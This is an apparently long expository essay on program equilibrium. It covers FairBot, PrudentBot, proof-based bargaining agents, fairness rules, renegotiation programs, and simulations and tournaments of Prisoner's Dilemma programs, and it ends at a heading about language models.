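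Adding CooperateBot changes the result a little. Let q be the share of opponents that are FairBots and c the share that are CooperateBots, with the rest DefectBots. FairBot and DefectBot both get 1 against a DefectBot. Against a FairBot, FairBot gets 3 and DefectBot gets 1, while against a CooperateBot, FairBot gets 3 and DefectBot gets 5. FairBot's average advantage over DefectBot is therefore 2q − 2c, which is positive if FairBots outnumber CooperateBots. PrudentBot also gets 5 against a CooperateBot, so its advantage over DefectBot is 2q, which is never negative.

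Sceptics have two good answers. First, a program can be safe to adopt but not worth the trouble. The first FairBot among DefectBots gets the same payoff as they do, but its proof search takes a lot of computation. Second, the best program depends on which programs the programmer expects it to meet. Someone who expects one particular CliqueBot should copy it and get 3, because FairBot would get only 1 against it. Programmers may have different expectations. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* points out that AI agents deployed by different parties will not generally start with the same beliefs about uncertain matters, or know each other's starting beliefs, unless someone coordinates them.

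The low risk makes up for part of this disagreement. In the mixture above, PrudentBot can be at least as good as DefectBot even if two programmers estimate q differently, so programmers with quite different beliefs could make compatible choices. Coordinating would be harder if many of them expected CliqueBots or opponents that punish programs like PrudentBot.

### Two meanings of "escape"

Some defenders reply that the sceptic's argument proves too much. Hume's rowers share a boat, a destination and the ability to feel each other's strokes. If these count as a protocol, then everyone who has ever coordinated was already following one. The argument would then apply equally to FairBots, CliqueBots and people who happen to choose the same meeting place, and could not show that any of them relied on more prior agreement than the others.

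A sceptic can accept this and reply that FairBot is one more example of what the regress of meta-protocols was meant to show, which is that every agreement rests on something the parties never agreed on. That objection then applies only to people who think proof lets programs cooperate with no shared background at all, and LaVictoire and colleagues don't claim that.

Much of the dispute comes from using "escape the regress" in two senses. It can mean that two parties don't have to settle anything with each other, given what their environment already supplies, or it can mean that they presuppose nothing at all. No pair of programs escapes in the second sense, since each program must at least be able to read or run the other, and both must be playing the same game.

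The first sense does distinguish CliqueBots from FairBots. Two strangers who want to use CliqueBot must agree on a text, which neither arithmetic nor the payoffs determine. Two strangers who write FairBots for the Prisoner's Dilemma need no further agreement, as long as both belong to a community where this template is customary and some authority guarantees the code. If one of them comes from a community that writes CUPODs, they have to discuss templates.

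Neither sense of "prior agreement" concerns the regress in which each party predicts the other's predictions. Critch's post *acausal normalcy* explains that two parties can each write a self-confirming argument about the other "without an infinite recursion". This can be true even if their programmers spent months negotiating the template for those arguments.

Parties that share a template may still have to settle which outcome their programs should aim for. Suppose the two companies use the same formal system and both adopt the rule "choose the cooperative outcome if there is a proof that the other program chooses it", but the first company takes the cooperative outcome to be B and the second takes it to be S. The first program then looks for a proof that the second chooses B, while the second looks for a proof that the first chooses S. Löb's theorem gives them neither proof, because a proof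 that both choose B would not make the second program choose B, and the same holds for S and the first program.

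## Games with several good outcomes: constructions that settle on one by proof

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games, programs like FairBot produce a coordination or bargaining problem without resolving it. Such a program follows the rule "if there is a proof that you will play your part in deal D, I play mine; otherwise, I play the fallback", where the fallback is what the players would do without a deal. If both programs name D, they reach it by Löb's theorem. If they name different deals, both proof searches fail, as they did for the two companies, and both programs play the fallback.

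A programmer could write a program that accepts several deals and looks for each in turn. But an opponent who expects this can submit a program that accepts only the deal it likes best. Averaging the players' views of what is fair has a similar problem. Suppose players X and Y can make a deal worth 3 to X and 2 to Y, written (3, 2), or a deal worth (2, 3). They can also choose between the two at random, and without a deal they get (0, 0). If X honestly reports that (2.5, 2.5) is fair, Y does better by claiming that (2, 3) is fair, because the average is then (2.25, 2.75). A better rule would let players who disagree about fairness reach some deal without rewarding exaggeration.

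### Accepting a worse deal for both

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes such a rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), using a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If your opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds provided you cooperate in all four, you would get 9 and your opponent 14. Accepting is better than getting 8, but if you would accept, opponents who can read your code would never offer you anything else.

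Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than your fair share only if your opponent also gets less than what you consider fair for them. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, while your opponent thinks you should get 11 and they should get 13. You can both accept a deal in which you get 10 and they get 11. Your opponent would have done better by agreeing to 12 each, so the rule gives nobody a reason to exaggerate their fair share. In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each player gets exactly what the other considers fair for them, so you would get 11 and your opponent 12.

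Under Armstrong's version, X thinks (3, 2) is fair, so X accepts only deals that give Y at most 2. Y thinks (2, 3) is fair, so Y accepts only deals that give X at most 2. The best deal that both accept is (2, 2). They could carry it out with a lottery that gives (3, 2) and (2, 3) a 40 per cent chance each and no deal a 20 per cent chance. Each player gets 0.5 less than from a fair coin toss between the two deals, but 2 more than from the fallback.

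X neither gains nor loses by exaggerating, because X's payoff depends only on what Y considers fair. If X had asked for (2.5, 2.5), the outcome would have been (2, 2.5), which is worth the same to X. Yudkowsky points out that if even a few players will accept an unfair deal, everyone else has a reason to make extreme claims. If two players dividing 100 each claim that 90 is their fair share, each gets 10 and they waste 80. Other commenters on the post worried about spiteful players, who could lower another player's payoff without lowering their own.

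Yudkowsky therefore prefers a small penalty: the further a deal falls short of what you consider fair for yourself, the less you let your opponent have. *Cooperative Oracles* gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation is worth 1 to each player. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give them 1.1 and the other player 0.8. A player who gets less than 1.1 allows the other at most 0.8 minus a tenth of the shortfall. The best outcome that satisfies both players is about 0.77 each. Without the penalty it would be 0.8 each, so discouraging extreme claims lowers each player's payoff by only about 0.03 here.

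In the two-company game, the first company thinks 4 and 1 is fair, and the second thinks 2 and 2 is fair. The first accepts only outcomes that give the second at most 1, and the second accepts only outcomes that give the first at most 2. Without a penalty, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. These are also the average payoffs from a lottery with equal chances of B, S and a mismatch. Both companies would do better by flipping a fair coin between B and S, but they would have to agree to it first. The fairness rule gets them something even when they don't agree on any efficient outcome.

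### Modal bargaining agents

Programs that search for proofs can implement this rule, but first they need a finite list of candidate deals. One way to construct the list starts from the payoffs that each player gets in the efficient outcomes that don't involve chance. For X and Y these are 2 and 3. The candidates are the possible deals that combine these payoffs, namely (3, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 2). The programs go through the list from the highest payoffs to the lowest:

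1. For (3, 2), X's program searches PA+1 for a proof that Y's program will play its part. Y's program skips this deal, because it gives X more than 2.
2. For (2, 3), Y's program searches PA+2 for a proof that X's program will play its part. X's program skips this deal.
3. For (2, 2), both programs search PA+3.

A program plays its part in the first deal for which it finds a proof, and otherwise plays the fallback.

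We can work out what the programs do using the Kripke model, whose worlds are numbered. In a given world, PA+n proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every lower-numbered world whose number is at least n. If there is no such world, PA+n proves everything. The table shows which deal each program plays its part in.

| World | X's program | Y's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
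| 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 3) |
| 3 and all later | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

In world 2, for example, X's first search fails because Y's program aims for (2, 3) in world 1. X's search in PA+3 then succeeds because no lower world is numbered 3 or more. From world 3 onward both programs choose (2, 2), so that is the actual outcome. Neither program needs to know in advance what the other considers fair.

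The rising proof levels are essential. Consider three programs that each accept deals A, B and C, and run all their proof searches in plain PA. The first tries the deals in the order A, B, C, the second in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. Any two different programs of the three play the fallback against each other. The first program plays its part in B only after its search for A has failed, and PA can't prove that it will do this, because PA can't prove that a search in PA fails.

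A stronger system can prove that a search in a weaker one fails, so the programs move up one level for each deal. This helps only if both programs look for the same deal at a suitable level. Suppose two programs both accept A and B but look for them in opposite orders. One looks for A in PA+1 and B in PA+2, while the other looks for B in PA+1 and A in PA+2. In worlds 0 and 1 they aim for different deals, in world 2 they swap deals, and from world 3 onward both play the fallback.

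In the basic construction, the players therefore share a list of candidates, an order and a rule that matches each position in the order to a proof level. The order is often easy to agree on. If each player's idea of fairness favours that player, as with X and Y, every order that runs from higher to lower payoffs leads to the same deal. Neither player then has a reason to prefer one such order to another, though they still need to settle on one. So premise 4 of the regress argument, that the parties rank the available meta-protocols differently, fails at this step.

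The bargaining problem returns if the players are too generous. If X thinks (2, 3) is fair and Y thinks (3, 2) is fair, both accept every efficient deal, and which one they get depends on the order. X then wants (3, 2) to come first, and Y wants (2, 3). One suggested remedy is for each player to accept only deals in which neither player gets more than in the deal this player considers fair. This leaves a single best deal for both, but it can be very wasteful. If two people are dividing a dollar and each thinks the other should have it all, they end up with nothing.

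### Proposals for doing without a common order

One proposal lets each program start with its own collection of possible orders for the deals. Each program repeatedly draws an order at random from its collection and looks for a proof that the other program has settled on the same one, using PA+1 for the first draw, PA+2 for the second, and so on. Once the programs have matched, they go through the deals in that order at higher proof levels. Suppose each collection contains ten orders and the two have only one in common. The chance that both programs draw it at a given step is 1 in 100, so the chance that they still haven't matched after 300 steps is about 5 per cent. If the collections don't overlap, the programs never match. The players must also share the list of deals and the numbering of the steps. A single shared random draw would be simpler, but the players would then have to agree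 on how to translate its result into an order.

Another proposal replaces the ordered list of deals with a list of numbers. Each program demands a payoff for its player, and incompatible demands give both players 0. The shared list contains possible values for the product of the two payoffs, such as 6, 4 and 0. For each value, a program finds the deal with that product that best fits its player's idea of fairness. For X these deals are (3, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0), and for Y they are (2, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 0). The proof searches for 6 fail. At 4, each program demands 2 if it can prove that the other demands at most 2 and that the demands are compatible. By Löb's theorem, both find this proof and demand 2.

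This design also handles generous players, by starting with a round in which each program demands a multiple of its fair share and the multiple gradually falls to 1. If two people are dividing 100 and each considers 40 a fair share, a fine enough set of multiples brings both close to 50. The players no longer need a common order of deals, but they must use the same multiples, proof levels and list of products. They can settle the list by fixing its largest value and the number of evenly spaced entries. All this is still less to share than a full description of each player's idea of fairness.

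In a third proposal, each program draws deals pseudorandomly from those its player accepts, with a bias towards deals that favour that player. At step i, it draws a deal in which it plays a and its opponent plays b, then searches PA+i for a proof of "if I play a, my opponent plays b". If it finds one, it plays a. The probability that both programs draw a given deal at the same step is proportional to exp(K₁u₁ + K₂u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs from the deal and K₁ and K₂ are the strengths of their programs' biases. This probability is highest near the deal that the fairness rule selects, so with strong biases and enough draws, the programs will probably settle close to that deal.

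Strong biases also make the search longer. Suppose X's program draws only from (3, 2) and (2, 2), and Y's draws only from (2, 3) and (2, 2). With K₁ = K₂ = 1, each draws (2, 2) about 27 per cent of the time, so they match after about 14 steps on average. With K₁ = K₂ = 5, the average is over 22,000 steps.

The researcher who proposed this said it works without prior coordination "in some sense". The players don't need a common order, because the step number takes its place. But both programs must number the steps in the same way and search at the same levels. They also need injectivity, meaning that stopping at different steps must lead to different outcomes. Without it, a program could play the same action at two different steps and face a different reply at each, so a proof of "if I play a, my opponent plays b" might not exist. A reader commenting on *a closer look at modal bargaining agents*,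 a post about this condition, suggested that each program check the exact level at which a given payoff becomes provable, but had not yet tested the idea.

Each proposal reduces what the players have to share, but none lets two arbitrary proof-searching programs bargain successfully. The things they must still share are mostly numbering schemes, which don't obviously favour either side. Disagreements about these are easier to settle than disagreements about who gets 3 and who gets 2, but a mistake can do just as much harm.

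*Cooperative Oracles* shows that the fairness rule can leave a choice open. Each player names a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable sets overlap. The procedure then picks an outcome from the overlap, provided no other outcome there is better for both players. If several qualify, it picks one arbitrarily. In one example, the second player always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma and considers any outcome in which it does so fair. The first player could cooperate with any probability from 0 to 1, and no choice of probability is better for both players than another. Two separately written programs would need to make the same arbitrary choice.

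### What proof can do in other games

In some games, modal agents cannot settle on any stable outcome. One is *matching pennies*, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, each player does best to choose at random with equal odds. But if the players submit modal agents whose moves involve no chance, the game has no equilibrium, even if the players choose at random which agent to submit.

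The numbered worlds explain why:

1. A modal agent's move can change only finitely many times as the world number rises, so above some number it always makes the same move.
2. An opponent can therefore use a program that, in each world, makes the move that would have won in the previous world, and stops changing its move after some large world N.
3. For any finite group of modal agents, a large enough N beats every agent in the group.
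4. There are only as many modal agents as whole numbers. If a player chooses among them at random, some finite group must therefore contain the chosen agent with a probability as close to 1 as the opponent likes. The opponent can beat that whole group.

Each player could therefore win almost every time against any fixed strategy of the other, but they can't both do so. Letting the agents themselves randomise solves the problem, because each can then choose heads or tails with equal odds. An equilibrium then exists in every game with finitely many players and actions, provided the payoffs are numbers that PA can suitably handle.

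Letting programs read each other's code can also help players coordinate a random choice without a shared coin. The first player chooses at random among several programs, each corresponding to one combination of actions for all players. The chosen program plays the first player's action in the real world, and its moves in the lowest worlds encode instructions for the other players. Their programs can read these instructions by proving what the first program would do if PA, or a slightly stronger system, were inconsistent. The players can then produce any joint lottery over their actions, including the 40–40–20 lottery for X and Y. But they must already share the encoding and know which player is sending the instructions, and the construction doesn't guarantee that every player will want to follow the instructions.

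In one Prisoner's Dilemma, this kind of coordination does produce an equilibrium that is better for both players than ordinary mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives 2 each, mutual defection gives 1 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 0. Two PrudentBots cooperate and get 2 each, but players who took fair turns at being the lone defector would average 5 each. An equilibrium with this average exists only if the players choose among programs of unlimited complexity. If the programs can nest their tests of how the opponent treats simpler programs only to a limited depth, and they don't randomise their own moves, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2.

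With three players, a coalition can upset any agreement. Suppose three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, which takes effect if at least two of them propose the same one. Whatever the division, two of the pirates can do better by agreeing to split the third's share. Two pirates can use proof to verify that they will both keep a bargain, but this doesn't stop the third from offering one of them a better deal.

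Proof is more helpful when the players know which outcome they are aiming for. An outcome may be better for everyone than some equilibrium of the original game. If agents can randomise their moves, each player can then submit a program that plays its part in the better outcome if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its part in the equilibrium. By Löb's theorem, the programs reach the better outcome, and no player gains by submitting a different program. But if several outcomes are better for everyone, each has its own set of programs, and the players must still choose the same set.

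### Whether further levels cost less

An endless regress of meta-protocols might do little harm if each further level of disagreement does less harm than the last. A participant in an online discussion made this argument about a bargaining solution called the ROSE value. ROSE can select several outcomes in the same game, so two players who both accept it may still disagree. They could then treat the choice among these outcomes as a new bargaining problem and apply ROSE again. This may also leave several outcomes, but they lie closer together, because ROSE guarantees each player at least the average payoff from choosing a player at random to dictate the outcome. A player's worst result is therefore much better in the second problem than in the first.

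The players can use this improved worst case as the fallback for the next round. If they disagree in the third round, they get the fallback reached so far, which should be close to an efficient outcome. If each round halved the remaining loss, ten rounds would leave less than a thousandth of the original loss. The players could then stop without agreeing on everything, because further agreement would gain them very little.

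The participant had not proved that the rounds converge in this way, and was unsure how the argument would extend to more than two players. Repeating a procedure doesn't always settle the dispute. Suppose X and Y use Armstrong's version of the fairness rule, reach (2, 2) and make it their new fallback. If X still insists that (3, 2) is fair and Y that (2, 3) is fair, every later round gives (2, 2) again. ROSE avoids this by limiting how extreme a claim can be. If X could dictate the outcome, X would choose (3, 2), and Y would choose (2, 3), so each player must get at least 2.5, the average of 3 and 2. In this game only (2.5, 2.5) gives both players that much, so the dispute ends at once.

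The argument therefore depends on both players accepting a limit on their claims, and they could disagree about that limit too. Anbarci and Yi's meta-bargaining mechanism also raises the fallback in stages and works only for parties that have accepted it. If the argument is right, it makes the regress matter less in practice but does not refute it. Two players who follow the same procedure lose little by disagreeing at the tenth level, but if they disagree about the procedure at the first level, they get only the original fallback.

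### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to guarantee a minimum payoff without requiring players to share an idea of fairness. They assume that each player submits the program that seems best given their beliefs about the other player. Those beliefs may be wrong, so the programs may not form an equilibrium in the usual sense. This is how both people in the meeting example came to submit "always my slot" and miss their meeting.

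A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program, its default, and a procedure for improving on a bad result. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default against the opponent.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Each program names a set of outcomes that improve on this result and that it would accept. The set can depend on how the other program chooses its own set.
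4. If the two sets overlap, a rule called the *selection function* picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both players, and the programs carry it out. If they don't overlap, the programs do what their defaults would have done.

The programs in this construction inspect each other's code, and the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem.

Each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff they receive in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call the pair of these lowest payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. If E is the set of efficient outcomes and u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, it is (min u₁(a), min u₂(a)), where each minimum is taken over all outcomes a in E. In the meeting example, slots 1 and 2 are worth (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1), which is what slot 3 provides. For X and Y it is (2, 2), and for the two companies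 it is (2, 1). Armstrong's version of the fairness rule produces the same outcomes when each side claims that its favourite efficient outcome is fair.

To see why a player would want such a program, suppose the defaults in the meeting example lead to (0, 0). The first person's program can add to its set all outcomes that give the second person exactly 1 and the first at least 1. The second person's program can add all outcomes that give the first person exactly 1 and the second at least 1. Only (1, 1) is in both additions, so the assistants now choose slot 3 if their programs would otherwise have failed to agree.

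In general, a player adds outcomes that leave them at least as well off as they would otherwise have been, and that give the other player no more than the larger of the guaranteed minimum and what that player would have got anyway. The result changes only if the other program accepts some of these outcomes, and then the player does at least as well as before. Adding them therefore seems to carry no risk, and the player doesn't have to give up any chance of their favourite outcome.

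The outcomes a program adds must depend on the other program. Suppose the second person's program would have accepted a lottery worth (1.5, 0.5), which selects slot 1 half the time and otherwise produces no meeting. If the first person's program always added (1, 1), the selection function might choose (1, 1) instead, and the first person would lose 0.5. A program that can take account of the other's set would add only outcomes that give the first person at least 1.5.

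The theorem requires the selection function to be *transitive*, meaning that adding outcomes at least as good for both players as the one it would have chosen cannot make either player worse off. Players must know one another's payoffs and, between programs that seem equally good to them, prefer the one that accepts more outcomes. They must also be certain that an opponent's program that doesn't renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program just as it would treat that program's default, and that an opponent won't respond to the additional outcomes by removing outcomes from its own set. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that an opponent has no reason to punish a player for these additions, because they don't give the opponent anything extra at the player's expense.

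Lukas Finnveden has since pointed out a problem with this argument. If a program always adds the extra outcomes, its opponent may have a reason to accept fewer outcomes than before, since the additions can make a failed negotiation less bad. A possible fix is to add the outcomes only if the opponent doesn't respond by accepting fewer, but nobody has yet shown that this works. The theorem still holds if players are certain that opponents won't punish them, but there is less reason to expect that certainty.

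The guarantee is also modest. Suppose two countries can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, while a war would leave each with −50. The worst efficient outcome for either country is to get none of the territory, so the guarantee is 0 each. This is much better than war, but it doesn't ensure that either country gets a share. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their assumptions cannot support a higher guarantee. In games where the players' interests partly conflict, players can have beliefs that satisfy the assumptions and still do no better than the minimum, even if their programs can renegotiate repeatedly. Guaranteeing that further rounds will eliminate the losses therefore requires more assumptions about what the players believe or claim.

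DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players have little reason to argue over which selection function to use. Suppose one function favours the first player and another favours the second. Under the first function, the second player can accept fewer outcomes, so that the overlap contains only the outcome that the second function would have picked. The players can therefore reach the same results under either function. If they expect their opponents to bargain equally hard in both cases, they are indifferent between the functions. They still have to pick the same one, but DiGiovanni and colleagues compare this to picking a common programming language, where the parties care more about matching than about which option they choose.

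This directly answers premise 4, because it describes a level at which the parties have no reason to rank the meta-protocols differently. It applies only when both players have submitted renegotiation programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can tell from the other's code whether it follows the right template, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work. If two programmers design different renegotiation procedures and neither program recognises the other's, both programs will run their defaults, even if there is an improvement that both players would have accepted.

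## Simulations, tournaments and language models: which programs get written

The theorems about FairBot describe what happens after two players have submitted it. They don't explain why players who have agreed on nothing would choose it. Equilibrium theory alone doesn't explain this either, because two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, however much the programs can learn about each other.

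Two CliqueBots, two FairBots or two PrudentBots also form an equilibrium, as do pairs of programs that compare code and enforce an unequal bargain. Players who expect different equilibria may reach none of them. For example, if one player submits FairBot and the other CliqueBot, both programs defect. Game theorists call this problem *equilibrium selection*.

One way to narrow the choice is to look for a program that never does worse than its rivals. In the table below, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

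| Your program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Cost of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ε |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2ε |

If analyzing an opponent doesn't reduce a player's payoff, PrudentBot does at least as well as each of the other three programs against every opponent in the table. Two players who expect only these opponents can therefore both choose PrudentBot and cooperate.

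### When analysis has a cost

The last column comes from a model, published online, that subtracts ε from a player's payoff for each level of nested reasoning about proofs in the player's program. DefectBot and CooperateBot have no such levels, FairBot has one, and PrudentBot has two because one of its tests needs a stronger formal system.

Even a tiny cost means that two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium:

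1. If your opponent submits FairBot, you do best with CooperateBot, which also gets 2 but saves you ε.
2. If your opponent submits CooperateBot, you do best with DefectBot, which gets 3.
3. If your opponent submits DefectBot, you do best with DefectBot too.
4. If your opponent submits PrudentBot, you do best with FairBot, which gets the same 2 as PrudentBot at half the cost.

With these four programs, two DefectBots are therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. But there is also a good equilibrium in which both players choose at random, submitting CooperateBot with probability ε, PrudentBot with probability ε/2 and FairBot the rest of the time. If ε is 0.1, these probabilities are 10, 5 and 85 per cent, and the average payoffs against such an opponent are:

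- CooperateBot: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, because it gets nothing against PrudentBot.
- FairBot: 2 − 0.1 = 1.9.
- PrudentBot: 2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.9, because it gets an extra 1 from each CooperateBot.
- DefectBot: 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

No player gains by switching, and the researcher who proposed the model argues that no other modal agent does better either. Each player gets as much as they would if both submitted FairBot. CooperateBots lose no payoff to guarding against defectors, and PrudentBots make up for their larger loss by exploiting CooperateBots.

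Deducting ε from FairBot's payoff also makes it harder for FairBot to become established. Suppose a share f of a population are FairBots and the rest are DefectBots. A FairBot gets 1 + f − ε on average and a DefectBot gets 1, so FairBots do better only if f is greater than ε. The first programmer to write FairBot therefore does worse than everyone else until enough others write it too.

Simulations of the model were more encouraging. The researcher started with populations containing all four programs and let the more successful ones become more common. When ε was small, nearly all the populations settled into a cycle in which FairBots were usually the large majority. Occasionally CooperateBots spread because they needed less computation, PrudentBots then spread by exploiting them, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots stayed rare. In a second simulation, players joined one at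 a time and chose whichever program did best against those already there. They never chose DefectBot unless the population had started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots.

The model measures computational effort by levels of nesting, which may have little to do with how long a program takes to run. A reader suggested using the length of the proof or the time needed to find it, so that a long and complicated opponent would count as harder to analyse. The players also all choose from the same four programs, so the model shows which of these would spread but not whether anyone would invent them.

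### Simulated populations

Duclaux and colleagues study a larger set of programs and charge nothing for analysis. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives 2 each and mutual defection 0 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. Players choose from eight programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defect |
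| TitForTatBot | Run the opponent against CooperateBot and copy its move |
| DBot | Run the opponent against DefectBot and do the opposite |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise, cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
| DupocBot | Cooperate only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates |
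| CupodBot | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects |

Duclaux and colleagues calculated every equilibrium of this game, including those in which players randomise. Both players always cooperate in one group of equilibria and always defect in another. In one further equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both players then cooperate in 61 per cent of matches and get 1.5 on average.

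DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it at least one time in nine. It keeps defectors from gaining by exploiting programs that cooperate more readily. If a player submits CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot the rest, a DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot. This averages 2, the same as cooperating. If the player submitted CooperateBot any more often, defecting would score higher than cooperating.

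Duclaux and colleagues simulated *replicator dynamics* to find out which equilibrium a population would reach. In these simulations, programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and made up between 15 and 100 per cent of the final population.

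These results support the view that players can come to use proof-based programs without agreeing to do so. Nobody in the simulation negotiates, and cooperation spreads because it benefits the players, much as a convention can in Lewis's account. But this takes many encounters, so two companies whose systems meet only once could rely on such a convention only if it already existed.

The simulation also builds in much of what sceptics say the players must share. Duclaux and colleagues fix a set of eight programs in advance and assume that both players know it. DupocBot is one of the eight and starts, on average, as an eighth of the population. All the proof-based programs also use the same formal system and the same limit on proof length. The simulation therefore shows only that DupocBot does well once it is available, not that independent programmers would think of it. CliqueBot and PrudentBot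 are not among the eight, so the simulation doesn't test how DupocBot would fare against them.

Changing the set of programs made only a small difference. Removing CupodBot did not change how many populations reached full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues then added two "troll" programs to the original eight. One of them cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0. Even so, 97.5 per cent of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, although 23 were still in full defection at the end. When Duclaux and colleagues also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, every population cooperated again. The troll recognises DupocBot by its exact code, so it cooperates with CIMCIC, even though CIMCIC treats all eight original programs as DupocBot does.

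Two of the matches among the original eight programs depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. The results above assume that DupocBot can't find the proof it needs in these matches. If it can, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues then stopped showing each program its opponent's code and gave it only the probability that the opponent was each of the eight programs. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its *caution*. The *transparency level* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0, when the program learns nothing, to 1, when it learns exactly which program it faces. They used two forms of this information, one in which programs that make similar moves are hard to tell apart and one in which programs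 with similarly structured code are.

The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about moves | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at these levels is sudden. With a caution of 0.8 and information about moves, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at level 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible and every simulated population reaches it. Below the levels in the table, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled and both players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. This pattern also depends on the unsolved problem. If DupocBot can find the proofs in question, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but cooperation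 no longer begins at a single level.

The levels look low partly because the players share a list of programs. Telling eight equally likely programs apart takes three bits of information, so a level of 0.48 is about 1.4 bits. A program without the list would have to consider every program its opponent might have written, and 1.4 bits would barely narrow the possibilities.

### Tournaments

Competitions show which programs people write when they aren't choosing from a fixed list. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports on a tournament held on the online forum LessWrong. It had 21 entries, each a single function in the programming language Scheme. Every program played one round against every other, with the opponent's code as its input and ten seconds to answer. The organiser encouraged entrants to discuss publicly how to achieve mutual cooperation, and people in that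 discussion mentioned PrudentBot and other modal agents. The entrants therefore shared more than strangers would, including easy access to the idea of proof-based cooperation.

None of the programs described in the discussion of the results searched for proofs. Three always cooperated. The top three ignored the opponent's code and chose moves at random, and the winner favoured defection. One entrant noticed before submitting that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but did not change it.

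The original ranking depended heavily on luck. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner dropped to third place on average, behind two programs that did examine their opponents. The new leader cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated. Against all others, it waited nine seconds and then defected. The delay was meant to make any opponent that simulated it run out of time.

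The program in second place is more relevant to the dispute over prior agreement. It simulated its opponent and copied the result, but only if the opponent passed a test of whether it could reproduce its own source code. Its author expected to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them. But hardly anyone else had written a program it could cooperate with, and in the original tournament it never cooperated, so it behaved just like DefectBot.

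Another entry searched its opponent's code for three words. It cooperated with the second-placed program because that program's code contained one of them, "quine", the term for a program that prints its own text. It also cooperated with DefectBot, whose code contained none of them. Both opponents defected, and the entry came last in the original tournament and in the reruns. Checking for a word is less reliable than finding a proof because a defector can include the word too.

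A later tournament on the prediction market Manifold used JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Filan, who took part, recalls that many programs cooperated if they found a string in the opponent's code that meant "I will cooperate with you", and otherwise defected. Filan thinks this rule doesn't quite make sense but is better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation. Each person could submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to bet on one program and submit two others that cooperated only with it, a prior agreement that one person can make alone.

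Entrants in the tournaments shared a programming language, rules and public discussion, but did not settle on a common template. The tournaments are weaker evidence about what programmers would do if more were at stake. A proof checker is hard to fit in 240 characters, and commenters on the Scheme tournament thought that many entrants had little experience with the language. The Scheme tournament also gave its prize only to the highest scorer, which favors gambling on a random program over seeking a reliable payoff. Oesterheld tells Filan that the checks for words in the earlier tournament didn't really reflect the strategic problem.

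One commenter on the Scheme tournament thought that most people had written something very simple, while the few who had tried harder had prepared for opponents like themselves. If so, the entrants had different expectations about what others would submit, and nothing in the tournament corrected them. But in the simulations, unsuccessful programs gradually disappear. Duclaux and colleagues included programs from the Scheme tournament in their simulations.

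### What language models write

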